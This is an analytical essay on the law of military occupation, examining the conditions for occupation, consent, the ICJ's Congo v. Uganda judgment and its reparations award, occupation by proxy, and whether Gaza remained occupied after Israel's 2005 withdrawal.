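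The principle is sound, because otherwise every successful ambush would suspend the inhabitants' protection. However, the finding overstated the German army's control in Yugoslavia. In the autumn of 1941, partisans governed the area around the Serbian town of Užice for about two months and ran an arms factory there, until a large German offensive drove them out. Under Ferraro's rule, if an army needs significant combat operations to recapture an area from the resistance, the area is not occupied until the army regains control. By that standard, the occupation of Užice had probably lapsed for those two months, though it continued elsewhere in Serbia.

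British military doctrine reaches a similar result using a different test. An occupation survives a temporarily successful rebellion only if the legitimate government has not effectively regained its authority and the occupying power suppresses the rebellion at once. "At once" is about as vague as "within a reasonable time". The American manual provides that a besieged fort that is still holding out does not end the occupation of the surrounding district.

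### Consent

A genuine invitation releases an army from the duties of occupation, but ownership of the land or a just cause for war does not. A state that wants to keep control without these duties therefore has a reason to obtain an invitation, or something that looks like one.

If two rivals claim to be the government, the consent that counts could come from the lawful government or from the one that actually ran the territory just before the foreign troops arrived. Ferraro prefers the government in control, because this keeps the test factual and avoids arguments about legitimacy.

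Governments do not always follow that preference. In January 2017 Adama Barrow, the winner of the Gambian presidential election, took the oath of office at his country's embassy in Senegal and asked for foreign help. His defeated predecessor, Yahya Jammeh, still held the capital. On Ferraro's view, only Jammeh could have consented to the entry of the West African troops who then crossed the border, yet other governments widely accepted Barrow's request as valid.

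A second apparent counterexample, Belgium in 1944, is easier to reconcile with Ferraro's view. The Allies had the consent of the government in exile, but the Germans had actual control before the Allies arrived. Ferraro's condition refers to the effective *local* government, and an occupying power does not become the local government by displacing it. If it did, the German command in Brussels could have decided whether the Allies were occupiers.

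Consent must also be genuine, valid and explicit. Ferraro uses the term "engineered consent" for cases in which an intervening state arranges for the host state to appear to agree. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan is a clear example. The Soviet Union said that the Afghan government had invited its troops. President Hafizullah Amin's government had earlier asked for Soviet troops, but it had not agreed to be overthrown, and on 27 December 1979 Soviet troops killed Amin. His replacement, Babrak Karmal, who had returned from exile with Soviet help, promptly requested Soviet assistance.

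Consent that a government gives after an occupation has begun is harder to judge. Some lawyers argue that such consent can never be free, because the government giving it is under the occupying power's authority. Ferraro thinks it can be free if a credible and representative local government emerges, and cites Iraq in 2004 as an example. The new Iraqi interim government agreed that the American-led forces should stay, and the UN Security Council endorsed the arrangement. Roughly 140,000 American troops remained in the country. Ferraro adds that the occupying power must really hand over authority, and that occupation law continues to apply if nothing changes in practice. Whether Iraq met that standard in the summer of 2004 is debatable. Ferraro does not think the Council's endorsement can settle such a question, because he believes the Council should not declare an occupation over when it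 continues in fact.

If it remains doubtful whether consent is genuine, Ferraro would presume that there is none, and occupation law would apply as long as the other conditions are met. His proposal is not an established rule, but it is sensible because a court that wrongly assumes consent deprives the inhabitants of protections they may urgently need. The opposite mistake is usually less serious, but it gives the army powers under occupation law, such as requisitioning supplies, that a host government might never have granted.

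He would apply the presumption above all in failed states, where no effective government exists to give consent. But as worded, his test requires that foreign troops have disabled, or could disable, the effective local government, and a failed state has none. This condition makes sense there only if it is enough that no local government can govern, whatever the cause.

### Four hard cases

Control of the air alone does not amount to occupation. Aircraft can ground a government's air force and destroy its ministries, but they cannot police a town or run its schools. After the Iraqi government withdrew its administration from the Kurdish north in October 1991, American, British and French aircraft patrolled the sky there without Iraq's consent. Iraq could no longer govern the region, so the second condition was arguably met. But the three states had hardly any troops on the ground, and Kurdish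 parties governed the region.

Presence has to be a separate condition because Ferraro phrases his other two conditions partly in terms of what an army could do. Suppose a powerful state could overrun a small neighbour in an afternoon, and both governments know it. The powerful state could disable the small state's government and rule in its place. Without the requirement of presence, it would already be an occupying power, with a duty to run hospitals in a country it had never entered. Ferraro calls such a result unreasonable. He does ask whether troops stationed just outside a territory could sometimes control it as well as troops inside, but he insists that an occupation cannot begin that way.

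**Invited troops that refuse to leave** can become occupiers without an invasion. Henry and Baudichau note that Ugandan forces in Congo became occupiers this way, having entered peacefully and then stayed against the government's will. But refusing to leave meets only the condition about consent. If the soldiers stay in their barracks while the local government runs the surrounding district as before, their presence may be unlawful, but they are not occupying the district. Ferraro's phrase about the government in place "at the time of the invasion" also needs adjusting in such cases, since the relevant moment is when consent ended.

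States can disagree about when consent has ended. Cuba has for decades demanded that the United States leave its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which it holds under a 1903 lease. The United States answers that a 1934 treaty keeps the lease in force until both states agree to end it or the United States abandons the base. Whether Cuba's consent still stands therefore depends on the law of treaties as well as on the facts.

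**A garrison that holds only the airports** is the most difficult of the four cases, because the answer depends on conditions in the rest of the city. If the government has collapsed and the garrison can quickly send patrols into every district, it may control the whole city from the airports. If the government or a rival army still runs the city, the garrison controls little more than the runways. Uganda accepted that it had "administrative control" at the airport in Kisangani, a Congolese city where Rwandan forces were also present, from September 1998. The International Court of Justice nevertheless found no evidence that would allow it to call the Ugandan presence at the airport an occupation.

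## Must authority be exercised, and by whom? Congo v. Uganda

The finding about Kisangani airport comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), usually called *Congo v. Uganda*. The judges had to decide which parts of Congo, if any, Uganda had occupied during the war of 1998 to 2003. Their answer depended on whether an army must actually govern a territory to occupy it, and whether a state can occupy territory through local forces that govern it.

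### The war and the two governments' arguments

Laurent-Désiré Kabila, a rebel leader, took power in Congo in May 1997 with the help of Uganda and Rwanda. He let Ugandan troops into eastern Congo, where his army was too weak to stop rebels from attacking Uganda. Relations had worsened by the summer of 1998, and on 28 July Kabila published a statement calling for foreign troops to leave. The Court found that Congo's consent had ended by 8 August at the latest, and that it had never covered more than action against rebels near the border.

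Ugandan troops nevertheless advanced. They took the towns and airports of Beni, Bunia and Watsa in August, Kisangani airport on 1 September, and the airport at Gbadolite, in the north-west, the following July. The last Ugandan troops left on 2 June 2003.

Congo claimed that Uganda had occupied a zone stretching from the eastern border to the far north-west. According to the judgment (full text online at Equipo Nizkor), Congo conceded that Ugandan soldiers were not in every part of this zone. It relied instead on the ability test, arguing that occupation legally depends on the occupier's "ability to assert its authority".

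Uganda's first main defence was that its soldiers could not have occupied such a vast area, because there had never been as many as 10,000 of them in Congo and they had stayed near the border and at strategic places such as airfields. Its second was that Congolese had run the administration. Two rebel movements, the Congo Liberation Movement (MLC) under Jean-Pierre Bemba and the Congolese Rally for Democracy, had held power in most of the zone.

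These defences are connected in a way that may weaken Uganda's case. An army can hold a region from a few airfields only if somebody else governs the territory between them. If the law counts only the governing that the army does itself, then leaving government to others both allows a small force to hold the region and prevents it from being an occupying power.

### "Substituted their own authority"

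The Court began by repeating Article 42, but in the next paragraph it asked whether Uganda's authority "was in fact established and exercised". Ugandan troops must have "substituted their own authority for that of the Congolese Government"; being stationed somewhere was not enough. The Court did not explain why the article's "can be exercised" had become "exercised", but lawyers who support the exercise test have relied on this passage ever since.

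The Court added that if Uganda had substituted its authority, its justifications for being there would be irrelevant, in line with the rule that an occupant's duties do not depend on its claimed title. Nor would it matter whether Uganda had set up a structured military administration. This makes the test considerably easier to meet, since a commander who gives orders to local officials may be exercising authority without any administrative staff.

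The Court also rejected Congo's sketch map, which outlined the occupied zone by connecting the places where Ugandan troops had been. Congo had to prove Ugandan authority area by area.

### Ituri

The Court found enough evidence only for Ituri, a district in the north-east on the Ugandan border. In June 1999 General James Kazini, the commander of the Ugandan forces in Congo, created a new province called Kibali-Ituri. In a letter of 18 June he appointed Adèle Lotsove as its "provisional Governor" and gave her suggestions on how to administer it. Uganda did not dispute this, and it was supported by material from the Porter Commission, Uganda's own judicial inquiry into looting in Congo. The Court also cited a UN report of February 2001, in which military observers described the Ugandan army as in effective control of Bunia, the district capital.

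Uganda answered that Kazini had wanted to restore order in the interests of the population, and that his superiors had disavowed the appointment and disciplined him. The Court considered it irrelevant whether he had disobeyed orders, because a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even against instructions. It found that Kazini's conduct in creating a province and choosing its governor was clear evidence that Uganda had exercised authority in Ituri.

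Even so, this is little evidence that Uganda occupied a district of about 65,000 square kilometres. Congo had also claimed that a Ugandan colonel acted as governor for several months in 2001, and that Ugandan officers removed at least two of Lotsove's five successors, sometimes under threat of force. The Court did not say whether it accepted these claims, although they would have supported its conclusion better than a single appointment did.

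According to Congo, Kazini's new province combined Ituri with a second district, Haut-Uele. If appointing a governor proved that Uganda had authority throughout her province, Uganda would also have occupied Haut-Uele, but the Court saw no specific evidence of Ugandan authority outside Ituri. The UN observers' report on Bunia may therefore have mattered more than its brief mention suggests.

### Kisangani and the rebel-held areas

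The Court gave no reason for its finding on Kisangani airport beyond the lack of evidence. Presumably the judges thought that running an airport was different from governing people, and nothing in the file showed Ugandan officers giving orders to the city's inhabitants. Kisangani was also hardly under the authority of either Uganda or Rwanda while their armies fought over it, in large battles in 1999 and 2000. Six days of shelling in 2000 killed more than 760 civilians and drove 65,000 from their homes.

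Uganda would have been the occupying power in the rebel-held areas if its own forces had exercised authority there or if the rebels had been acting for it. The Court found no specific evidence that Uganda's forces had exercised authority in those areas. As for the rebels, it accepted that Uganda had trained and supported the MLC's soldiers, but not that it had created the movement or controlled how Bemba used the help. The Court noted that Bemba had insisted in November 1999 that he, not Uganda, was in control of the military venture. This is weak evidence, because any rebel leader with foreign backing has reason to present himself as independent. But Congo had to prove that Uganda was in control, and nothing the Court had seen proved it.

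Uganda's support for the MLC was still unlawful, because it amounted to military intervention in Congo's civil war. But it did not make Uganda responsible for order and safety in the places the MLC held.

### The duty of vigilance

In Ituri, Uganda owed the duties in Article 43 of the Hague Regulations. According to the International Court of Justice, these included protecting the inhabitants from violence, whoever committed it. Uganda was therefore responsible both for its soldiers' abuses and for "any lack of vigilance" in preventing abuses by others, including rebel groups acting on their own.

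The duty mattered a great deal in Ituri because two of its peoples, the Hema and the Lendu, were in conflict. According to UN reports, Hema had seized land from Lendu with encouragement and military support from Ugandan soldiers, and about 10,000 people died in the clashes of August 2000. According to one report, Ugandan troops "stood by during the killings". The Court found persuasive evidence that Uganda's army had incited ethnic conflict and had done nothing to prevent it.

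Outside Ituri, Uganda was responsible for its own soldiers but had no general duty to restrain anyone else. On the looting claims, the Court did not find that Uganda's government had a policy of exploiting Congo's natural resources, but it had ample evidence that Ugandan soldiers, including the highest-ranking officers, had taken part in looting. Their looting was unlawful wherever it happened. In Ituri, Uganda was also responsible for failing to stop private persons from looting.

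### Two judges' objections

In his separate opinion, Kooijmans (2005) agreed with the finding on Ituri but thought that the word "substituted" narrowed the law without justification. He relied on the Oxford Manual of 1880 and the modern American and British manuals, which require only that an invader has disabled the local government and can replace it. Kooijmans argued that Uganda had disabled Congo's government in the north-east by holding the airports and military bases, the region's nerve centres of government, and that the rebels would have found it much harder to take the area without the invasion. He therefore considered it legally irrelevant whether Uganda governed directly or left much of the work to local forces.

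He also explained why occupiers now govern less openly than they used to. In 1907 governments generally assumed that an occupier would set up an administration, which made the occupation easy to identify. Since then states have outlawed war, and "occupation" has become a term of reproach. Occupiers therefore tend to leave government to rebels or transitional authorities, or to set up no administration at all, so a court that looks for direct government may miss most modern occupations.

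This explanation is convincing, but Kooijmans too readily infers that a force able to keep a government out is also able to replace it. Soldiers at a few airfields may be able to do the first but not the second, especially if a rebel movement with its own army holds the towns. The Oxford Manual also gives him little support, because it requires the invader to be "alone in a position to maintain order", and by Uganda's account the rebels were maintaining it.

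Kooijmans also reasoned that most of the occupation ended on 10 July 1999, when Congo, Uganda and four other states signed the Lusaka Ceasefire Agreement. The agreement recognised the two main rebel movements as participants in rebuilding the Congolese state, so in his view authority was shared from then on, and Uganda remained an occupying power only in places it fully controlled, such as Ituri. This fits badly with a factual test, because the agreement changed the rebels' standing without changing who could exercise authority on the ground. Ugandan troops still held the same airports the day after the signing.

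Parra-Aranguren (2005) made the opposite objection in *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren*, arguing that the evidence did not prove that Uganda had occupied the whole of Ituri. In his view, appointing a governor does not prove that she or the general who appointed her could govern, or did govern, the whole province. Nor does control of Bunia prove control of the province, just as the Congolese government's control of Kinshasa does not prove that it controls all of Congo. He also pointed out that Congo, in its separate case against Rwanda, had said that Rwandan troops were occupying Orientale, the province that had included Ituri.

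His criticism partly addresses a finding the Court did not make. He refers throughout to the province of Kibali-Ituri, while the Court found an occupation only in the district of Ituri. Nor do the many armed groups he lists in the area disprove an occupation, because local fighters do not end one if the foreign army could overcome them. According to UN investigators, Ugandan commanders had backed first one side and then the other. But he was right that the Court never asked how far from Bunia the Ugandan army could enforce an order.

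Parra-Aranguren also questioned whether the Court had taken into account that Article 43 requires only effort. The Court had considered the difficult terrain when it excused Congo for failing to control rebels along the border, but it rarely did so when judging Uganda. He added that more than 15,000 UN soldiers had failed to rid the region of rebel groups after Uganda left. This would be a good defence for an army that had tried and failed to keep the peace, but it does not help an army that stirred up the fighting.

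The two judges' objections are compatible. The Court may have adopted too strict a test and then found, on too little evidence, that Uganda had met it in Ituri.

### Denmark and the refusal to govern

Ferraro agrees with Kooijmans that the Court misread the law. He argues that post-war case law, several military manuals and most scholars support the ability test, and he uses wartime Denmark as an example. Germany invaded the country on 9 April 1940 and met only brief resistance. The Danish government stayed in office until August 1943. German forces could have taken over at any time but chose to let it function. Ferraro says that under the Court's test, Germany would not have counted as occupying Denmark.

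A defender of the exercise test could reply that Germany did exercise authority in Denmark, since the Danish government felt bound to meet German demands. In 1941, for example, Denmark banned its Communist Party under German pressure. The reply has some force, but it broadens "exercise" to include what a local government does because a foreign army could replace it. On that reading, the exercise test comes close to the ability test, and the Court should have examined more closely what Ugandan officers could have made the Congolese rebels do.

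His other argument is that the exercise test rewards bad faith. An army could refuse to police the streets or supply food and then argue that it was not an occupying power because it was not governing. The inhabitants would then have no protection, because their own government could not provide it. In *Congo v. Uganda*, for example, Uganda would have had a better defence in Ituri if General Kazini had never appointed a governor and had left the district to its militias.

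These considerations favour the ability test as a legal rule, although they do not prove that it was already the law in 2005. The exercise test has a practical advantage, because a court can verify what an army did more easily than what it could have done. But the evidence is easiest to find against armies that govern openly, which are the least likely to be evading their duties. The Court's wording in a 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories is closer to the ability test.

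### Occupation by proxy

Lawyers call it occupation by proxy when a foreign state controls the local forces or authorities that govern a territory. Ferraro requires that the state have overall control of the local group and that the group have effective control of the territory. He counts the group's fighters as the state's agents, so their presence satisfies the requirement of troops on the ground. Without such a rule, a state could avoid an occupier's duties by installing a friendly militia.

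The term "overall control" comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had to decide whether Bosnian Serb and Bosnian Croat forces were acting for neighbouring states. A state has overall control of an armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activities. The state need not direct particular operations, which the *Nicaragua* test would require.

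In its 1997 trial judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the tribunal accepted that a foreign power could occupy territory "solely through the acts of local *de facto* organs or agents". In 2000 other trial judges applied the idea in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, who had commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia. They held that Bosnian Muslims' property had been in occupied territory when it was destroyed, because Croatia was the occupying power in the Bosnian Croat enclaves through its overall control of the Bosnian Croat forces.

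Three years later the judges in *Naletilić* disagreed with the Blaškić judgment. They considered overall control enough to make a conflict international, but held that an occupation requires "a further degree of control". Ferraro replies that the judges confused control over a territory with control over a group that controls the territory.

Ferraro is right to separate the two, but under his test a state could plan a militia's campaigns, have no say in how the militia runs courts or hospitals, and still owe the inhabitants duties that it could not perform. He objects to occupation without troops partly because it would have that same result. The further degree of control that the *Naletilić* judges required would make good sense if it meant control over how the militia governs as well as how it fights.

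*Congo v. Uganda* gives the theory only modest support. Ferraro reads the judgment as examining whether Uganda had overall control of the rebels. The Court did ask whether Uganda controlled them, which would have been pointless if occupation by proxy were impossible. But it never used the term "overall control", and it left open how much control would have been enough. In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, it rejected overall control as a test of whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts.

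A more recent example is eastern Ukraine, where pro-Russian separatists proclaimed "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk in 2014. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a legal blog, the European Court of Human Rights decided in January 2023 that the separatist-held areas had been under Russia's jurisdiction from 11 May 2014 until at least 26 January 2022. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), decided that July, the court extended the period to 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The American Society of International Law describes the ruling as a unanimous finding that Russia had effective control over both "republics".

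Russia thus could not escape responsibility under the Convention by leaving the government of these areas to separatists. However, the judges were deciding on human rights jurisdiction, for which a state's influence over local authorities counts directly. The court had also found in 2023 that Russian soldiers were in the region from April 2014. The case therefore does not establish that a state can occupy territory without any of its own troops there.

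### Condemning occupation itself

In its formal ruling against Uganda, the Court listed "occupying Ituri" among the acts that had violated the ban on the use of force. Kooijmans thought this was a mistake. In his view, Uganda's illegal use of force had breached *jus ad bellum*, and the occupation was only the outcome of that breach.

Kooijmans's concern was mainly practical. Governments already avoid the word "occupation" because people associate it with aggression and oppression. He cited the British lawyer Christopher Greenwood, who believed that states comply poorly with occupation law mainly because they are reluctant to admit that it applies. If a court treats occupation as a violation in itself, a state that admits to being an occupying power comes close to admitting that it has broken the UN Charter. Kooijmans regretted that the Court might have added to states' reluctance.

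A court can find an occupation without such an admission, but admissions still matter because courts usually rule late. The judgment came two and a half years after the last Ugandan soldiers had left Ituri. While they were there, the inhabitants depended largely on Uganda's willingness to apply the rules.

One phrase in a ruling probably made little difference, though, since the United States and Britain had already avoided calling themselves occupying powers in Iraq two years earlier. The Court's wording also has some merit. Holding another state's territory by force can be seen as a continuing use of force, and a ruling against the invasion alone might have implied that it was acceptable to stay. The Court did not say whether this was its reasoning, and the legal scholar Yaël Ronen, cited in the legal journal JUSTICE (2025), has pointed out that it never expressly stated why the occupation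 was illegal.

### The reparations judgment

In 2005 the International Court of Justice obliged Uganda to compensate Congo but left the two governments to negotiate the amount. They failed to agree, and the Court decided the amount in its *Judgment of 9 February 2022*.

| Type of damage | Congo's minimum claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and other harm to people | $4.35 billion | $225 million |
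| Property | $240 million | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1.04 billion | $60 million |
| The economy as a whole | $5.71 billion | nothing |
| Total | $11.35 billion | $325 million |

Congo received less than three per cent of what it had claimed. The Court refused a further $125 million that Congo had requested for a reconciliation fund and for non-material harm. Uganda was to pay in five annual instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026 (Ventura, *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*).

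The claim for damage to the economy failed because Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain link to Uganda's conduct. The Court awarded a "global sum" for each of the other categories, a single amount set without calculating each loss. It was certain that Uganda had caused serious harm, but the evidence did not allow precise figures. It estimated that Uganda was responsible for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths, and that the war had displaced 100,000 to 500,000 people in Ituri alone.

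A state that claims compensation must normally prove that the other state's wrongful act caused its loss. The International Court of Justice reversed this burden for Ituri because Uganda had been the occupying power there. Uganda had to compensate Congo for injuries in the district, including those inflicted by third parties, unless it proved that a particular injury did not result from its failure to meet its duties. Judge Parra-Aranguren had wanted Congo to prove, for each unlawful act, that Uganda had committed it or had been occupying the area at the time.

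Uganda objected that the Hema and the Lendu had been in conflict for more than a century before its troops arrived. It relied on the 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, where the Court refused compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica because nobody had proved that Serbia could have averted it. The Court replied that the cases were not comparable, because Uganda's concerned an occupation. Reversing the burden of proof is reasonable here, since an occupying power is usually better placed than anyone else to show what it did to protect the inhabitants.

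Outside Ituri, the burden of proof stayed with Congo. Uganda did not have to pay for the rebels' acts as such, and Congo could recover for them only where Uganda's unlawful support for a group was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of the damage. For some of the damage, Congo had proposed that Uganda pay 45 per cent, because about that share of the country had been under Ugandan influence. The Court found no basis for this in law or in fact. The boundary of the occupation also limited the compensation for wildlife, which covered the Okapi reserve and Virunga National Park only where they lay inside Ituri.

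It is impossible to say how much the reversed burden of proof added to Congo's compensation. The reversal applied only to causation, so Congo still needed evidence of the injury and its scale. The Court also did not divide its global sums for harm to people and property between Ituri and the rest of the country.

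## Did Israel's control of Gaza survive its withdrawal?

Uganda kept troops in Congo but left most of the governing to others. In 2005 Israel did almost the reverse in Gaza, withdrawing the troops it had stationed there but keeping several powers that usually belong to a government. Lawyers have argued since then about whether Gaza was still occupied. The International Court of Justice addressed Gaza in advisory opinions in 2024 and 2025, but its judges disagreed about what the first opinion had decided.

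### What Israel gave up and what it kept

Israel captured Gaza in 1967. From 1994, under the Oslo Accords, it transferred much of the civil administration to the Palestinian Authority, which had limited powers of self-government, while Israel's army and settlers stayed. In 2004 Ariel Sharon's government decided to leave, and by 12 September 2005 Israel had removed its 21 settlements in Gaza and withdrawn its soldiers.

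*Separate Opinion of Judge Iwasawa* (2024) quotes the Israeli government's April 2004 outline for the withdrawal, which stated that there would afterwards be "no basis for claiming that the Gaza Strip is occupied territory". In the same outline, Israel reserved the right to guard Gaza's land perimeter, keep exclusive authority over its airspace and carry out security activity off its coast. In the version that the cabinet approved in June, the government dropped the sentence about occupation and wrote instead that the withdrawal would dispel claims about Israel's responsibility for the people of Gaza.

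UN commissions of inquiry have described what Israel kept, and so have Jaber and Bantekas (2023), in *The Status of Gaza as Occupied Territory Under International Law*:

- **Borders.** Israel controlled every land crossing except Rafah, on the Egyptian border. Even there it had influence, because only Palestinians with passports could cross, and only people on a population registry that Israel controlled could get one.
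- **Air and sea.** Drones flew over Gaza almost constantly, and the navy usually kept fishermen within three to nine nautical miles of the shore.
- **The buffer zone.** The army enforced a no-go strip inside the fence, generally 100 to 300 metres wide. After a truce with Hamas collapsed in 2008, it widened the strip to as much as 1,500 metres, and the zone then covered about 17 per cent of Gaza.
- **Money and records.** Israel collected taxes on imports and exports, and nobody could obtain or change an identity card without its approval. Gaza also used Israel's currency.
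- **Supplies and building.** Israel supplied most of Gaza's electricity. After the war of 2014 it also had to approve the drawings and the quantities of material for large construction projects.

Palestinians governed inside Gaza. The Islamist movement Hamas won the Palestinian election of January 2006 and drove the Palestinian Authority's forces out of Gaza in June 2007. It then ran the police, the courts and the ministries, and had its own army. Israel declared Gaza "hostile territory" and tightened its restrictions on people and goods. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, did some of the work that the Fourth Geneva Convention assigns to an occupying power, which neither Israel nor Hamas was doing. By 2023 it was teaching about 300,000 children in Gaza and providing health care to some 900,000 patients.

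### The case that the occupation ended

Israel's Supreme Court gave the official position its fullest judicial support in *Al-Bassiouni v. Prime Minister* (2008). Residents of Gaza and human rights groups had challenged the government's decision to cut fuel and electricity supplies, saying the cuts would harm hospitals. The court dismissed the petition, holding that Israel had lacked effective control over events in Gaza since September 2005 and so had no general duty to look after the residents or keep public order there.

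The judges decided whether Israel still occupied Gaza by considering whether it could perform an occupier's duties. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupying power to maintain order and civil life, and they found that Israel could no longer do either. An effective Palestinian government ran the territory and would have resisted any attempt to replace it, so Israel would have had to reconquer Gaza first. Ferraro makes a similar argument for requiring troops on the ground.

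The Court held that Israel still had some obligations, which it derived from the armed conflict with Hamas, Israel's control of the crossings, and Gaza's almost complete dependence on Israeli electricity after decades of Israeli rule. The law of war ordinarily imposes duties on the parties to an armed conflict. The Court's critics cite the other two as evidence of occupation, and the judges did not explain which body of law made them sources of obligation. Jaber and Bantekas reasonably complain that nobody could tell from the judgment what duties Israel still had.

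Yuval Shany, an Israeli international lawyer, reached the same conclusion about Gaza's status. He reasoned that the Palestinian Authority, though weak in 2005, was better placed to govern the territory than an army that had left. In Verfassungsblog's *The ICJ’s Treatment of Questions of Occupation in Gaza* (2024), Shastikk Kumaran summarises Shany's view that Israel could not be an occupier without troops on the ground, though it might owe duties under human rights law and the law on the conduct of hostilities. Shany has called for a less rigid test of occupation because the existing one fits Gaza so badly.

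*Congo v. Uganda* also supports this position, as Iwasawa notes. If occupation requires authority that a foreign army has "established and exercised", it matters a great deal that Israel appointed no governor in Gaza after 2005 and gave no orders to the ministries there.

### The case that it continued

Gisha, an Israeli organisation that works for Palestinians' freedom of movement, catalogued Israel's remaining powers in "50 Shades of Control". It argued that what matters is who makes the decisions that shape people's lives, and summed up its view as "This is not disengagement; this is remote control". For example, ten students from Gaza wanted to study in the West Bank, but Israel had banned all students from Gaza from doing so, and its Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2007. The judges called Gaza's status fluid and unique.

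Jaber and Bantekas make a legal argument for this view. Gaza covers only 365 square kilometres, and Israeli troops stationed along most of its land border could reach any part of it quickly. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's reasoning in *Naletilić*, that ability is equivalent to being present. Aircraft made up for the lack of garrisons. In 2004, after the withdrawal plan became public, the head of Israeli military intelligence spoke of learning to control a territory from the air when holding it on the ground was no longer legitimate.

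The two lawyers argue that Hamas's rule did not end Israel's control, because Israel could have cut off power and basic food, and Gaza's government could not then have functioned. They also argue that armed resistance did not end the occupation, just as partisans had not ended Germany's occupation of Yugoslavia. They answer the objection that Israel would have had to reconquer Gaza by saying that Israel had never tried to. The Israeli government wrote that its 2008–09 offensive was not meant to restore an Israeli presence.

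Their best evidence of presence is the buffer zone, which Israeli soldiers sometimes patrolled and regularly fired into. They report 1,150 shootings and four farmers killed between 2018 and 2020. But they go too far in saying that no foreign government could create such a zone without effective control of the territory. An army can keep people out of a strip of land by shooting at them from outside. This gives it power over that land, but does not show that it could run a town several kilometres away.

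The precedents are also weaker than they seem, because neither tribunal had to consider an army that had left. The German army had garrisons throughout Yugoslavia and Greece, and the Bosnian Croat forces in *Naletilić* were fighting in and around Mostar. Jaber and Bantekas accept that Gaza may not meet the conventional test. They argue that the conditions for a long occupation to continue should be more flexible than those for a new one to begin, so their case is partly a proposal to change the law.

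Iwasawa writes that a UN fact-finding mission, the UN special rapporteur and the European Union all regarded Gaza as still occupied after Israel's withdrawal. Jaber and Bantekas also count the Security Council among the supporters of this view, but its support is more doubtful. In Resolution 1860 (2009), the Council called Gaza an integral part of "the territory occupied in 1967", which is true whether or not the occupation later ended.

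### Paragraphs 86 to 94 of the 2024 opinion

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of Israel's policies in the territory it had occupied since 1967. The Court answered on 19 July 2024, and *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (Becker, 2025) reprints its opinion with an introduction. Israel submitted a five-page statement and did not attend the hearings, so most of the evidence about Gaza came from UN inquiries. The Court excluded Israel's response to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 from its analysis because the Assembly had sent its question before the attack.

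The Court dealt with Gaza's status in a few steps:

1. It repeated Article 42 and confirmed that the West Bank and East Jerusalem were still occupied (paragraphs 86 and 87).
2. It noted that it had expressed no view on Gaza in the Wall opinion of 2004. Israel had placed Gaza under its effective control in 1967 and had withdrawn by 2005, but UN inquiries had found that it kept many powers there (88 and 89).
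3. It asked whether and how the withdrawal had affected Israel's *obligations*. A state occupies territory "when, and to the extent that, it exercises effective control over it" (90).
4. It held that a state that has established effective control can keep it without troops in the territory. The state must be able to enforce its authority, "including by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time" (91).
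5. It concluded that the decisive question was whether authority "has been established and can be exercised". An occupying power that withdraws may keep obligations to the extent that it can still exercise elements of its authority in place of the local government, and does so (92).
6. It found that Israel had kept "key elements of authority" over Gaza, including control of the borders, the movement of people and goods, import and export taxes, and the buffer zone (93). Israel's obligations had therefore "remained commensurate with the degree of its effective control" (94).

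Paragraph 91 sets out a test for an absent army that could still impose its authority on the territory, and paragraph 92 sets out a different one for a state that has kept only some elements of authority. The Court applied only the second test to Gaza and never found that Israel could have enforced its orders in Gaza City within a reasonable time. Grote, in *The Janus Face of ‘Effective Control’*, makes the related criticism that the Court treats effective control first as something a state either has or lacks, and then as a matter of degree. Whether the duties of occupation can vary by degree is a separate dispute.

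Both tests require troops for an occupation to begin, but not for it to continue. Grote and Ferraro both consider this rule essential. Under this rule, Israel's control of Gaza's borders counted as a remnant of occupation partly because Israel had once governed the territory inside them.

### Did the Court decide that Gaza was occupied?

Judge Iwasawa, who agreed with most of the Court's opinion, read it as finding that some obligations under occupation law continued after Israel's withdrawal, without taking a position on whether Gaza itself was still occupied. His reading fits the way the Court framed its question in paragraph 90.

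Kumaran thinks the opinion makes more sense if Gaza was still occupied, because the Court treated Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem as a single territorial unit throughout. The Court's main conclusion also supports this reading. It held, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, expressly including Gaza, was unlawful. Three of the dissenting judges observe in *Joint opinion of Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu* (2024) that "occupation" and continued presence "as an occupying Power" mean the same thing. If so, the Court can hardly have left Gaza's status open while holding that Israel was unlawfully present there as an occupying Power.

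But the territory's unity is a poor reason for finding that any one part of it is occupied. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the Court required proof for each area. *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* relies on that judgment to argue that each region needs its own analysis.

Cleveland also objects that the Court never said which obligations Israel still had in Gaza, found no breach of any of them, and made no further use of its finding. In her view, Israel had no general duty to keep order there because Hamas ran the daily administration. But she thinks Israel's control of the crossings and its limits on food imports and fishing gave it at least part of the duty to ensure food and medical supplies, and a duty to facilitate relief. Her ten-page opinion is more useful than the Court's nine paragraphs for understanding what Israel owed Gaza before October 2023.

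Tomka and colleagues would have left Gaza out. The Court found Israel's presence unlawful mainly because of settlement and annexation, but they pointed out that Israel had dismantled its settlements in Gaza and that the Court had identified no plan to annex it. They also thought the Court had too little evidence to judge how far security justified Israel's remaining control. That is a serious objection to the finding of illegality, but it does not affect Gaza's status, which does not depend on Israel's reasons.

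The fourth dissenter, Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, objected to what she called an indiscriminate use of occupation law. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Sebutinde* (2024), she argues that governments have criticised other occupations, such as those of Western Sahara and Northern Cyprus, less severely. Such a double standard would not help to establish who controlled Gaza. She quotes Article 42 in her paragraph on the subject but does not apply it to the facts.

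### Could Israel have enforced its authority?

The most damaging criticism of the Court's finding is factual. Kumaran accepts that an occupation can outlast the withdrawal of troops, but he doubts that Israel could still exercise authority inside Gaza. He wrote in October 2024, after a year of war in which Israel had used enormous force without regaining full control. Hamas was still fighting, and a Hamas-run health ministry was still operating.

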